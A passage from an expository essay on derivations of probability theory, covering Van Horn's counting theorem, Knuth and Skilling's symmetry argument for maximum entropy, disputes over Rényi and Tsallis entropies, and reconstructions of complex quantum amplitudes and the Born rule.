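Van Horn argued that this requirement is the project's purpose. A logic that worked for only one subject would have little value, and mathematics would have made little progress if every new field had needed its own rules of deduction. Van Horn also denied that a finite set of statements limits plausibilities to finitely many values. For example, if a point lies somewhere on the perimeter of a right-angled triangle, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle gets taller and narrower, because that side then makes up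 more of the perimeter. Even a single statement can therefore have infinitely many plausibilities, because there are infinitely many possible states of information about it. Caticha gave much the same reply in 2009.

The reply works against the twelve points. Adding four more points with weights 3, 2, 6 and 8 supplies the missing chain. The first point has plausibility 3/5 given the first two, the first two have plausibility 5/11 given the first three, and the first three have plausibility 11/19 given all four. The plausibility of the first point given all four would then have to be both 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19, so no single F works for both the old points and the new ones.

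However, requiring universality changes what the theorem proves. A person who holds Halpern's plausibilities about twelve events, and has no views about anything else, is not inconsistent, but the rule behind those plausibilities cannot be a general method of reasoning. Knuth and Skilling's unlimited supply of copies has a similar role in their theorem, since it requires a rule to work even for problems that nobody has posed.

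### Van Horn's theorem without numbers

Van Horn's *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) drops F, S and the density condition. Its theorem does not assume that plausibilities are numbers or that any two of them are comparable. It concerns a function that takes a statement A and a premise X, both written in the symbols of logic, and returns a plausibility. The premise must contain everything relevant, because the function takes no other input about the subject.

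There are four requirements:

- Replacing the premise by a logically equivalent one changes nothing, nor does replacing A by a statement that is equivalent to it given the premise.
- Defining a new symbol does not affect the plausibility of statements that do not mention it.
- Adding information that shares no symbols with A or X does not affect the plausibility of A.
- If, given X, A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

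The proof reduces every question to counting. One example is the plausibility of a given the premise "a or b". The premise can be true in three ways: both hold, only a holds, or only b holds. By the requirement about definitions, introducing a new symbol for each way, t₁, t₂ and t₃, does not change the plausibility of a. Given these definitions, a is equivalent to "t₁ or t₂". The premise and the definitions together are equivalent to "exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true", plus definitions of a and b in terms of the new symbols. Those definitions of a and b can then be dropped, since nothing else mentions a or b. The plausibility of a given "a or b" is therefore the plausibility of two possibilities out of three, whatever the possibilities are about.

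Next, add an irrelevant premise, such as that a card belongs to exactly one of four suits. Each of the three possibilities splits into four, and two out of three becomes eight out of twelve. The plausibility must stay the same, so it depends only on the fraction. To compare 2/3 with 3/4, write them as 8/12 and 9/12. "One of the first eight" implies "one of the first nine", but the converse fails, so 2/3 is strictly less plausible. The plausibilities therefore line up exactly with the fractions from 0 to 1, and any two of them are comparable after all. On that scale,

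P(A | X) = (number of ways A and X can both be true) / (number of ways X can be true)

This is Laplace's classical ratio of favourable cases to possible cases, which is a theorem here. The sum and product rules follow by counting. For the product rule, if X can be true in n ways, B is true in p of those, and A and B are both true in m, then m/n = (m/p) × (p/n).

The requirements about equivalent statements, new symbols and irrelevant information are symmetries in the strict sense, since each describes a change that leaves plausibility the same. Unlike regrouping, they also imply that consistently renaming symbols doesn't change plausibility, so if exchanging two symbols produces an equivalent premise, the statements they represent are equally plausible. This is Laplace's kind of symmetry, and it fixes the probabilities of the atoms, which Cox's theorem and Knuth and Skilling's leave open.

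The strict order requirement is also necessary because, without it, a function could still qualify if it returned only "true", "false" or "unknown". A commenter on Van Horn's online post about the theorem, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, objected that the requirement gives every logically possible situation a probability above zero. Van Horn replied that someone whose premise does not rule out a situation has no basis for treating it as impossible.

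### Where unequal probabilities come from

Given only that exactly one of the statements by the suspects in the tarts case is true, Van Horn's theorem assigns a probability of 1/3 each to Alice, the Knave and "no one". Probabilities of 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 require a more detailed premise with nine possibilities, of which two point to Alice, four to the Knave and three to no one.

Van Horn illustrates this with a puzzle by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Three boxes have two drawers each. One box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds one of each. Someone opens a drawer of the second box and finds gold. The probability that its other drawer also holds gold is 2/3, although the box must be either the gold one or the mixed one, which suggests 1/2. The premise describes all three boxes, so the count includes arrangements of the other two. If the second box is the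 gold one, the other two can be arranged in four ways, because they can swap places and the coins in the mixed box can swap drawers. If it is the mixed one, the other two can only swap places, which gives two arrangements. The other drawer therefore holds gold in four of the six arrangements.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected equal weights for all possibilities because they seem to make learning from experience impossible. If every sequence of black and white balls is equally probable, then after a hundred black balls the probability that the next is black is still 1/2. Van Horn answers that the premise should include how the observations are connected. Suppose the premise is that a bag holds either three black balls and one white, or one black and three white, and that each draw picks one of the four balls and puts it back. Counting both possible bags, there are 32 possibilities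 for two draws. The first ball is black in 16 of them and both are black in 10, so seeing one black ball raises the probability that the next is black from 1/2 to 5/8.

Counting can also give strange results. With no information, "it will rain tomorrow" has probability 1/2. Adding the premise that rain requires clouds leaves three possibilities (rain with clouds, clouds without rain, and neither), so the probability of rain falls to 1/3. Adding that rain also requires humid air lowers it to 1/5. Van Horn could reply that anyone who finds these numbers absurd knows more about the weather than the premises contain. That is probably true, but it makes the result depend heavily on how completely someone can write down what they know. Van Horn leaves open whether such premises can express "soft" information, such as a tendency for two things to occur together.

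*Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) also returns to Laplace. It argues that Kolmogorov's and Cox's axioms specify only how to calculate one probability from another. To supply the starting values, it adds the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when no evidence favours one statement over another. It treats probability as a measure of evidence and defines the probability of A as the evidence for A divided by the evidence for "A or not A". Van Horn derives equal probabilities from requirements about symbols and premises, whereas this paper takes indifference as an axiom and defends it as a matter of "pure reason".

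## How the rule for independent systems leads to entropy

The sum and product rules do not determine the values of the atoms. Often someone knows only a few totals, such as an average or the size of a group, and many sets of values match them. Knuth and Skilling argue that their symmetries also determine how to choose among these sets, which is to minimise one particular function, H, while matching the known totals. For probabilities, this means maximising entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Jaynes had recommended maximising entropy in 1957, but did not prove that it was the only acceptable method.

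### Left-handed, blue-eyed kangaroos

The astronomer Stephen Gull and Skilling, who used the method to process images, illustrated the choice with kangaroos. In their example, a third of kangaroos are left-handed, a third have blue eyes, and nothing else is known about them. The problem is to estimate what proportion have both traits. If that proportion is *a*, the two known totals determine the proportions in the other three groups.

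| | Blue eyes | Other eyes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handed | a | 1/3 − a | 1/3 |
| Right-handed | 1/3 − a | 1/3 + a | 2/3 |

Any a from 0 to 1/3 fits. To choose one, we minimize H, which we suppose is a sum of four terms, one for each group. Adding a small proportion of kangaroos to "both" and to "neither", and removing the same proportion from each of the other two groups, leaves the totals unchanged. At the minimum, neither this shift nor its reverse can lower H, so the slopes of H at "both" and "neither" must have the same sum as the slopes at the other two groups.

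When H is the sum of p log p, which is the negative of entropy, its slope with respect to each p is log p plus a constant. Adding the logarithms of proportions is equivalent to multiplying the proportions, so a(1/3 + a) = (1/3 − a)², which gives a = 1/9. This is a third of a third, so blue eyes are equally common among left-handed and right-handed kangaroos.

When H is the sum of the squares, the slope is 2p, so a + (1/3 + a) = 2(1/3 − a) and a = 1/12. A quarter of left-handed kangaroos then have blue eyes, compared with three eighths of right-handed ones, although nothing in the given information implied a correlation. If each trait occurred in only a tenth of kangaroos, minimising the sum of squares would imply that none had both.

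### From products to logarithms

Knuth and Skilling derive H in two steps, first showing that it is a sum with one term per atom. Facts about separate atoms can be joined, and H ranks them by how demanding they are. Joining is associative, and joining the same unrelated fact to each of two facts preserves their ranking, so the theorem about joining supplies a scale on which H adds. The theorem's gaps apply here too, and its premise about order is less well supported here. Knuth and Skilling say that an extra constraint always increases H, but if someone has calculated 1/9 and then learns that 1/9 is correct, the minimum of H stays the same.

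Additivity alone doesn't exclude the sum of squares, which is also additive. The second step excludes it. Suppose some facts determine the values of the suits in a pack of cards, others determine the values of three musical keys, and none mentions both. Knuth and Skilling take the value of each pair from the direct-product rule, so it is the product of its members' values, and they require minimising H to give the same answer. At the minimum, the slope of H at each pair must be a sum of contributions from the constraints. Facts about suits contribute an amount that depends only on the suit, and facts about keys contribute one that depends only on the key. Writing x and y for the values of the suit and the key, and H′ for the slope,

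H′(xy) = λ(x) + μ(y)

where λ and μ are unknown functions. Setting y to 1 shows that λ is the same as H′ apart from a constant, and setting x to 1 shows the same for μ. Therefore

H′(xy) = H′(x) + H′(y) − B

where B is H′(1). A function that turns products into sums in this way is a logarithm, so H′(m) = B + C log m for some constant C. Integrating gives

H(m) = A + Bm + C(m log m − m)

The erratic solutions that caused trouble for the product equation do no harm here, because none of them is the slope of a function.

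The algebra is sound, so the result depends on the product that H has to reproduce. The direct-product rule did not work for the bowl of fruit, but here Knuth and Skilling apply it to any two systems described by separate facts. Someone who knew only that half of the twenty pieces of fruit were apples and half were spoiled would conclude that five were spoiled apples, but there were only two.

### Divergence and entropy as special cases

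The constants A, B and C depend on what H is for. To measure how far new values w have moved from earlier values u, Knuth and Skilling choose constants that make H zero, its minimum, when nothing has changed:

H(w | u) = Σ (u − w + w log(w/u))

They call this the divergence of w from u. For a change in probabilities from q to p, it reduces to Σ p log(p/q), because each set of probabilities totals 1. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the tarts problem, the crumbs changed the probabilities from 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 to 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, a divergence of 0.057 in natural logarithms. The reverse change has a divergence of 0.060. A distance would be the same in both directions, and Knuth and Skilling conclude that no distance between measures is compatible with their symmetries.

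If the evidence had proved the Knave guilty, the divergence would have been −log(4/9), or 0.81. This is the surprise at learning something that had a probability of 4/9. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possibilities:

S = −Σ p log p

The entropy formula comes from choosing constants that make H zero when one possibility is certain. In the tarts problem, the entropy is 1.06 before the crumbs are considered and 0.95 afterward, compared with 1.10 for three equal probabilities. Shannon had derived the formula by assuming three properties. One was that when a choice is made in stages, the total uncertainty is that of the first stage plus the average uncertainty of the later stages. Knuth and Skilling derive all three properties instead of assuming them.

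### Shore and Johnson's axioms

John Shore and Rodney Johnson had reached the same formula in 1980 by placing conditions on the answers that a method of inference gives. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list their axioms:

- The answer is unique.
- Relabelling the states makes no difference.
- It makes no difference whether one treats separate subsets of states on their own or as parts of the whole.
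- It makes no difference whether one treats independent systems, with independent constraints, separately or jointly.

Later versions add that, without any information, all states are equally probable. The axiom about subsets plays the same role as Knuth and Skilling's first step, and the axiom about systems plays the same role as their second. The resemblance comes from Skilling's earlier published axioms for maximum entropy, which *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference* calls "clearly inspired by" Shore and Johnson's.

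Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, a paper first published in 1995, objected that the proofs of uniqueness were flawed or rested on unreasonably strong assumptions. The axiom about systems asks only for agreement between separate and joint treatment. In their proof, Shore and Johnson took it to mean that the joint probabilities are products. Without that reading, Uffink found, a whole family of rules survives, each of which maximises

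(Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

for some positive number q. As q approaches 1, the rule becomes Shannon's. The entropies named after Alfréd Rényi and Constantino Tsallis are increasing functions of this quantity, so for the same q they pick the same probabilities. Minimising squares is the case q = 2.

| q | Rule | Kangaroos with both traits | Left-handers with blue eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Maximise the sum of square roots | 0.122 | 0.365 |
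| 1 | Maximise Shannon's entropy | 1/9 = 0.111 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Minimise the sum of squares | 1/12 = 0.083 | 1/4 |
| 3 | Minimise the sum of cubes | 1/18 = 0.056 | 1/6 |

### The dispute over other entropies

Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) defended Shannon's entropy in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, for the reason given in the title, which the kangaroo problem illustrates well. Tsallis replied that strongly correlated systems need a different entropy, because Shannon's does not stay proportional to their size. *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment* (2015) countered that proportionality to size is a result of inference and cannot be one of its premises. That seems right for problems like the kangaroo one, where nobody knows enough about the system to say how its entropy should grow with size.

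Jizba and Korbel sided with Uffink. They point out that the absence of an interaction from the constraints is not evidence that the systems are uncorrelated. In one of their examples, which uses a pair of quantum particles, maximising Shannon's entropy for some measured averages gives an entangled state even though an unentangled state fits the same data. Entangled particles are correlated in a way that no mixture of unentangled states can reproduce. Rules with q of 2 or more avoid this entanglement. But the measured quantity belongs to the pair as a whole, so the example doesn't involve separate facts about separate systems. Nobody had assumed that maximising entropy always avoids entanglement, and the example shows only that it doesn't.

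Joint probabilities don't have to be products to reproduce the known averages of each system. In the kangaroo example, every row of the table gives proportions that add up to a third left-handed and a third blue-eyed. Some defences of Shannon's entropy are therefore too strong, such as the argument by Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Rényi entropy yields artificial biases'"*, that only products are sure to reproduce those averages.

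By 2026 several papers were treating Uffink's correction as settled. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) says that Shore and Johnson relied on an unjustified hidden assumption, and uses other entropies to build models of networks. In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025) advise ecologists and economists to give up Shannon's entropy when strong correlations make the product assumption fail. They describe the results of other entropies as "revealing the potential correlations between subsystems". However, the figure of 1/12 in the kangaroo example comes from the choice of q, so it isn't evidence about kangaroos.

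Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, gives the most careful statement of the weaker axiom. Under this axiom, when two systems have independent constraints, inferring their joint probabilities and then summing them to get each system's probabilities should give the same result as inferring each system alone. A small example shows that this excludes some members of Uffink's family, although Korbel says that it permits them all.

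A three-sided die numbered 1, 2 and 3 has a known average of 210/89, about 2.36, and an unrelated bent coin has a known 71/178 chance of heads. Minimising the sum of cubes for the die alone gives its faces probabilities of 0.138, 0.365 and 0.497. Minimising it for the die and coin together gives joint probabilities, in units of 1/178, of 1, 29 and 41 with heads and 23, 37 and 47 with tails. The faces now have probabilities of 0.135, 0.371 and 0.494, so including the coin has changed the result for the die. Every q except 1 and 2 fails in this way. The sum of squares also fails when minimising it makes some probability zero. With Shannon's entropy, including an unrelated system never changes the result.

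The other members of the family meet only a still weaker condition, which applies when someone already knows that the systems are independent and so considers only products. Σ p^q for the pair is then the product of the sums for each system, and the two can be treated separately. But anyone who knows that handedness and eye colour are independent gets 1/9 whatever the value of q. Uffink was right that the proof assumed products without justification, but requiring separate and joint treatment to agree, as Korbel states the requirement, is enough to select Shannon's entropy from the family. *Maximum Entropy* (2009) also concluded, against Uffink, that a consistency axiom for independent systems leaves only the logarithmic entropy.

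Trésor and colleagues respond to Uffink by adding an axiom. They show that requiring the same answer when a problem is split up or described more coarsely still leaves a broad class of divergences. To single out the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they also require that separate pieces of information not interfere with each other. In their example, the rooms of a building have different rents. If one fact gives the total rent for a floor and another gives each room's share of that total, correcting the total should not change the inferred proportions of people in those rooms. This requirement is also a demand for independence, and they describe it as one, although it never assumes that joint probabilities are products.

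### Whether silence about a correlation is a symmetry

A symmetry settles some problems of this kind. Suppose that half of all kangaroos were left-handed and a third had blue eyes. Exchanging "left" and "right" would leave this information unchanged, so blue eyes would have to be equally common among left-handed and right-handed kangaroos. A sixth of all kangaroos would then be both left-handed and blue-eyed, and every rule in the table gives that answer.

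When a third of the kangaroos are left-handed, no such exchange is possible, because the two groups differ in size. We could divide the right-handers into two groups, each as large as the left-handers, and treat all three as interchangeable. Doing the same with eye colour gives nine equal combinations, each with a proportion of 1/9. But we aren't told that right-handed kangaroos come in two such groups. Associativity doesn't help either, because the four squares have the same total whatever order we add them in.

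Treating an unmentioned correlation as absent is therefore a policy. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016), which retells the problem with a quarter of kangaroos left-handed, explicitly sets unmeasured correlations to zero "as a prior assumption". This is a good policy for anyone who must give a single answer, because it lets people work on unrelated problems separately, and anyone with evidence of a correlation can add it as a further constraint. Choosing q = 2 or q = 1/2 instead means assuming a particular correlation before there is evidence for it.

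Knuth and Skilling go further and say that any other formula would give "unjustifiable answers", but their six symmetries don't include the assumption that separate facts describe independent systems. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) argues that if nobody knows whether two systems are independent, maximising Shannon's entropy is no longer the least committal choice, because it assumes that they are. In the kangaroo example, it gives 1/9 whether a zoologist has established that the traits are unrelated or has never looked. That doesn't justify another value of q, which would be just as committal, but someone could also decline to choose and report that between none and a third of kangaroos have both traits.

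## The same symmetries with pairs of numbers, and quantum theory

Paths can be joined and chained, just as statements can. A particle may reach a detector by either of two paths, and a long path is a chain of shorter steps, so regrouping should make no difference to paths either. Yet in quantum experiments the probabilities of alternative paths do not add. This gave Knuth and Skilling two reasons to extend their argument to physics. They needed to show that such experiments do not refute the sum rule, and if regrouping is as powerful as they claim, they should also be able to derive from it the rules that physicists use for these paths.

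### Two slits

In the standard experiment, a hot filament emits electrons towards a screen with two slits, and a wall of small detectors stands behind the screen. Each electron sets off one detector. Suppose an electron sets off a certain detector with probability 0.01 when only the left slit is open, and with the same probability when only the right slit is open. When both slits are open, the probability can be anything from 0 to 0.04, depending on where the detector is, whereas adding the two probabilities would give 0.02.

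In Richard Feynman's 1948 formulation of quantum theory, each path a particle could take has an amplitude. An amplitude is a complex number, which is a pair of real numbers that one can draw as an arrow. The arrow's direction is the amplitude's phase. When a particle could take either of two paths and nothing records which one it takes, the amplitudes add, which means placing the arrows end to end. When one step follows another, the amplitudes multiply, so the arrows' lengths multiply and their angles add. The probability is the square of the final arrow's length, which is called the Born rule after the physicist Max Born.

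In the example, each slit contributes an arrow of length 0.1. If the arrows point the same way, they add up to an arrow of length 0.2, and the probability is 0.04. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel, and the probability is 0. If they are at right angles, the probability is 0.02, which is the sum of the probabilities for each slit alone.

*Quantum Theory and Probability Theory* (Goyal and Knuth, 2011) argues that none of this violates the sum rule. The prediction of 0.02 depends on the classical assumptions that every electron goes through one slit or the other, and that closing one slit does not affect electrons that go through the other. Without these assumptions, "the electron arrived with both slits open" is not the same statement as "it arrived through the left slit or through the right", and probability theory does not connect the three numbers. This is a good defence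 of the sum rule, but no rule ⊕ can combine these probabilities, since 0.01 and 0.01 can give 0, 0.02 or 0.04. The result must depend on something besides the two probabilities.

### Three ways to multiply pairs

*Origin of Complex Quantum Amplitudes and Feynman's Rules* (Goyal, Knuth and Skilling, 2009) adds a second number to supply the missing information. Its "pair postulate" gives each path two real numbers and makes the path's probability depend on both. The paper does not assume the pairs are complex numbers.

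A path here is a sequence of measurement results, which avoids any claim about what the particle does between measurements. For example, silver atoms pass through three magnets in turn, and a detector at each magnet registers result 1 or 2. The sequences [1, 1, 1] and [1, 2, 1] join to make [1, (1, 2), 1], where a single wide detector in the middle responds to both results without distinguishing them. The sequences [1, 2] and [2, 1] chain to make [1, 2, 1]. Joining and chaining have five symmetries. Joining doesn't depend on order or grouping, chaining doesn't depend on grouping, and chaining distributes over joining from either side.

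The first step is to show that joining adds the pairs component by component, after a suitable change of scale. The proof for single numbers relied on strict order, which pairs lack because nothing makes (2, 1) larger or smaller than (1, 2). Goyal and colleagues instead assume that ⊕ is continuous, and cite a theorem by Aczél and Hosszú that needs some further technical assumptions. The quantum derivation therefore keeps the continuity assumption that Knuth and Skilling took pride in removing from the classical one. Skilling and Knuth later dropped continuity here too, but only by using their shorter list of premises, which does not guarantee addition.

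Because chaining distributes over joining, each number in the resulting pair must be a weighted sum of the four products u₁v₁, u₁v₂, u₂v₁ and u₂v₂, which gives eight unknown weights in total. Associativity leaves five possible rules, apart from changes of axes. In two of these, the probability depends on only one number of each pair, so the pair postulate excludes them. The remaining three are complex multiplication and two related rules.

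| Rule | u chained with v | (2, 1) chained with (3, 2) | Size, which multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | (u₁v₁ − u₂v₂, u₁v₂ + u₂v₁) | (4, 7) | √(u₁² + u₂²): √5 × √13 = √65 |
| Dual | (u₁v₁, u₁v₂ + u₂v₁) | (6, 7) | u₁, ignoring its sign: 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Split-complex | (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, u₁v₂ + u₂v₁) | (8, 7) | √(u₁² − u₂²): √3 × √5 = √15 |

Each rule also has a phase that adds when two pairs are multiplied. For complex numbers the phase is the arrow's angle, so 26.6° and 33.7° make 60.3°. For dual numbers it is the ratio u₂/u₁, so 1/2 and 2/3 make 7/6. For split-complex numbers it is the rapidity corresponding to that ratio. The rapidities add, while the ratios combine like speeds in relativity, so 1/2 and 2/3 make 7/8. Angles repeat after 360°, but the other two phases can increase forever.

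Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry alone cannot narrow the options further. One of the surviving options is ordinary probability. Suppose that, under the dual rule, the probability is the first number, which is never negative, and the second number is ignored. Probabilities then add when paths join and multiply when they chain, and all five symmetries hold. So the symmetries do not favour quantum theory over classical probability, and only the requirement that both numbers matter excludes the classical case.

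### A phase that nobody can observe

To choose among the three rules, Skilling and Knuth connect pairs with probabilities. Along a chain, probabilities and sizes multiply, and phases add. The logarithm of the probability must therefore be α times the logarithm of the size plus β times the phase, for some constants α and β.

The probability depends on only part of the information in a pair. Another combination of size and phase has no effect on it, so no observation can reveal that combination. Skilling and Knuth reason that shifting this hidden quantity would change nothing, so its probability distribution must be uniform. But a uniform distribution can't cover an infinite line, because every finite stretch would have probability zero. The hidden quantity must therefore wrap around, which requires complex multiplication and β = 0, so that the hidden quantity is the angle. The probability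 is then the arrow's length raised to the power α.

The step from "unobservable" to "uniform" relies on Laplace's kind of symmetry, not on regrouping. The rejection of the other two rules is also awkward for Skilling and Knuth, who say they make no assumption involving infinity. A uniform distribution over an enormous but finite range would avoid the paradox, and on their own view a limit nobody will ever reach has no practical consequences.

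### Why the probability is a square

To find α, Skilling and Knuth imagine two independent sources, each of which supplies particles at an average rate of one per unit of time. Each source has an arrow of length 1 pointing in a random direction. Combining the sources should give an average rate of 2. For a power α, the average over all directions is

Γ(α + 1) / Γ(α/2 + 1)²

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions: Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers.

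| Power α | Arrows aligned | At right angles | Opposite | Average over all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.83 | 0 | 3.40 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Among positive powers, only the square gives 2. The equation has another solution, near α = −0.79, which Skilling and Knuth don't mention. It would make shorter arrows stand for higher rates, so adding a very strong source to a weak one would leave a rate close to the weak one's. That rules it out, because rates must also add when the sources differ in strength.

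The 2009 paper derives the squaring rule without using random phases. Suppose a measurement gives the result m, and a different measurement immediately afterwards would give 1 or 2, with amplitudes of lengths a and b. If a detector that responds to both results without distinguishing them replaces the second measurement, it disturbs nothing, so repeating the first measurement immediately must give m again. The particle can return to m through 1 or through 2. Reversing a step flips the sign of its angle, so these two paths give arrows of lengths a² and b², both with an angle of zero. The arrows add, so the probability of m is (a² + b²)ᵅ. This must be 1 whenever the probabilities of 1 and 2, aᵅ and bᵅ, add to 1. If α were 1, lengths of 0.6 and 0.4 would give 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the undisturbed particle would fail to repeat its result almost half the time. With α = 2, the probability is always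 1.

Goyal and colleagues use the same experiment, together with the reversal of paths, to exclude the dual and split-complex rules. They mistakenly say that no invertible form of reversal is compatible with the dual rule, but leaving every pair unchanged would be compatible. Their conclusion still holds because they also cite experiments in which a step and its reverse are equally probable. Given that equality, the dual rule fails the test of the repeated measurement.

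In their 2011 paper, Goyal and Knuth give another argument, which requires that paths can reinforce each other as much as they can cancel. In the two-slit example, α = 1 would allow probabilities from 0 to 0.02, so the paths could cancel but never reinforce each other. With α = 4 the range would be 0 to 0.16. Only α = 2 gives a range centred on 0.02. This is the least convincing of the three arguments, because it assumes a balance between reinforcement and cancellation that a derivation of quantum theory ought to explain.

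Each of the three arguments needs a premise about the physical world: that average rates add, that an indiscriminate detector disturbs nothing, or that interference is balanced. These premises are reasonable and testable, but they are not symmetries of joining or chaining.

### Why two numbers

Skilling and Knuth defend the pair postulate by pointing out that any observation is an interaction between a target and a probe. They call it "natural to suppose" that two objects require two numbers, but immediately add that the numbers may not belong to the target and the probe separately, which removes most of the reason for expecting two. The 2009 paper gives a better reason by treating the postulate as a form of Niels Bohr's principle of complementarity, under which a full description of a system contains twice as much as any one measurement can reveal. The derivation assumes this claim about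 nature and does not prove it.

Köplinger, Habeck and Goyal (2025), in *Operational reconstruction of Feynman rules for quantum amplitudes via composition algebras*, drop the postulate and see what is left. They assume that amplitudes include the real numbers, that a path which reads the same in both directions has a real amplitude, and that probability varies continuously with amplitude. Five systems remain:

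- real numbers
- complex numbers
- split-complex numbers
- quaternions, which have four components and for which the order of multiplication matters
- a split version of the quaternions

In all five, the probability is quadratic in the amplitude. Köplinger and colleagues found no reason in their model to exclude the split-complex numbers or either kind of quaternion.

The argument from two random sources does not single out complex numbers either. A real amplitude of size 1 is either +1 or −1. If each sign is equally likely, two such amplitudes add to size 2 half the time and cancel the other half. The average rate is 2ᵅ/2, which equals the sum of the two separate rates, 2, when α = 2. The squared sizes of quaternions with random directions also add on average. Random phases and additive rates therefore explain why probabilities are squares for any number of components, but the amplitudes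 are complex because of the choice to use exactly two components.

Köplinger and colleagues also report a counterexample to the 2009 axioms, in which joining multiplies two complex numbers and chaining takes the exponential of the product of their logarithms. Taking logarithms turns joining into addition and chaining into multiplication, so the example is complex arithmetic on another scale, apart from the usual ambiguity of complex logarithms. The 2009 theorem allows for such changes of scale, so the counterexample is less damaging than it sounds.

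Despite these gaps, the derivation addresses a more basic question than many of its rivals do. *Local Uniqueness of the Born Rule on Categories with Complex-Weighted Morphisms* (2026) takes complex amplitudes as given and derives only the Born rule, and it credits Goyal and colleagues with the "logically prior question" of why amplitudes should be complex at all. Regrouping is not the only candidate explanation, however. *The relativistic reason for quantum probability amplitudes* (2025) argues that complex amplitudes follow from requiring probabilities to be the same for all observers in relativity.

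### Whether experiments require complex numbers

No experiment on a single system can exclude real amplitudes. *Quantum theory based on real numbers cannot be experimentally falsified* (Hoffreumon and Woods, 2026) describes the standard translation from complex to real amplitudes, which adds a two-state system to store the real and imaginary parts of every amplitude separately. All the probabilities stay the same. But the translation can turn a measurement in one place into a measurement across several places at once, so the real and complex theories might still differ when people far apart make separate measurements.

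In 2021 Renou and colleagues argued that quantum theory makes different predictions if it uses only real numbers instead of complex ones. In their set-up, one source sends a pair of particles to Alice and Bob, and a second, independent source sends a pair to Bob and Charlie. Bob measures his two particles together. Complex quantum theory predicts that Alice's and Charlie's results, when grouped by Bob's result, will be more strongly correlated than real quantum theory allows. Experiments have since found correlations above the limit for real quantum theory. *Gap between quantum theory based on real and complex numbers* (2025) reports that the difference between the two theories can be made arbitrarily large.

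The result depends on how one represents independent sources. Renou and colleagues required the joint state of the two sources to be a product of a state for each. Hoffreumon and Woods object that nobody can observe whether a state is a product, only whether separate measurements on the two sources give statistically independent results. In ordinary quantum theory the two conditions are equivalent. In real quantum theory, some states that are not products still show no correlation under any separate measurements. Hoffreumon and Woods prove that if such states count as independent, real quantum theory can reproduce every prediction of ordinary quantum theory for any finite network of this kind. They extend the proof to experiments with many successive rounds of measurement.

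Others have reached similar conclusions by changing the rule for combining systems. *The Locality of Quantum Theory Does Not Require Complex Numbers* (2025) does this with a representation that uses only real numbers and has the same statistics as the complex theory. *Locality Implies Complex Numbers in Quantum Mechanics* (2025) accepts that the experiments exclude only the standard real theory, but argues that the alternatives all introduce hidden operations that act across a distance, which is hard to reconcile with independent sources. The review *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) states the 2021 result with its condition: the theories are distinguishable if independent sources have product states.

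Hoffreumon and Woods seem to be right about what the experiments can prove. It may be sensible to prefer theories without hidden correlations, but that is a preference rather than an experimental result. With the bowl of fruit, someone could count the spoiled apples to find out whether two properties were independent, but no count can reveal the correlations in dispute here.

None of this refutes the 2009 derivation, which considers one system at a time and has no rule for combining independent ones. It assumes from the start that amplitudes are pairs of real numbers, and its theorem concerns how those pairs multiply. But because of the dispute, supporters of the pair postulate cannot defend it by citing an experiment that requires two numbers.

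### How much support the classical derivation gains

Skilling and Knuth think the quantum case strengthens the classical one. They write that any change to the rules of probability would conflict with the symmetries and therefore with quantum theory, and "quantum theory works". The support is weaker than they suggest, because their derivation of quantum theory assumes the classical rules. It applies the product rule to successive steps, and its requirement that two unit sources average 2 is a sum rule for rates. The success of quantum theory is therefore evidence for the premises as a whole, and someone who doubted the classical rules could not use it to test the regrouping argument on its own.

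Other derivations of the Born rule have a similar dependence. Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, examines five of the best known, including Andrew Gleason's theorem and several by supporters of the many-worlds interpretation, and concludes that each either assumes additivity or has a gap without it. Zhang shows that two weaker conditions do not imply additivity: certainty has the value 1, and the value of an outcome doesn't depend on what else one measures with it. The counterexample gives each outcome the square of its share of the possibilities. With two basic outcomes, each gets 1/4, while "one or the other" gets 1. Zhang's analysis does not cover Goyal and colleagues. Skilling and Knuth could answer that they already derived additivity from the symmetries of joining, but then any flaw in that derivation would also affect their derivation of the Born rule.

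The more useful contribution is the distinction between "or" and "both slits open", because with it the two-slit experiment no longer looks like a counterexample to the sum rule. Electrons passing through two slits obey all the symmetries of joining and chaining, yet one number per path is not enough to determine the result. Knuth and Skilling's classical derivation therefore depends on the premise that one number per statement is enough, which regrouping does not justify.

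## Assumptions that are not symmetries, and the rival systems that drop them

Giving each statement a single number is one of five assumptions that Cox, Caticha, and Knuth and Skilling all make and that regrouping does not justify. For each assumption, critics have built, or started to build, a theory without it.

| Assumption | What it means in the tarts problem | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement has one real number | Anyone can rank "Alice did it" against "no one did it" | Imprecise probability |
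| The values of the parts determine the value of the whole | The values for Alice and the Knave determine the value of "someone stole the tarts" | Dempster–Shafer theory |
| Order is strict | If "no one" becomes more credible and Alice stays the same, "Alice or no one" becomes more credible | Possibility theory and ranking theory |
| One rule covers every subject | The rule for joining suspects also joins the faces of a die | Mixed use of probability and possibility |
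| Statements obey the distributive law | "Someone did it, at night" means "Alice did it at night, or the Knave did it at night" | Quantum logic |

### Ranking any two statements

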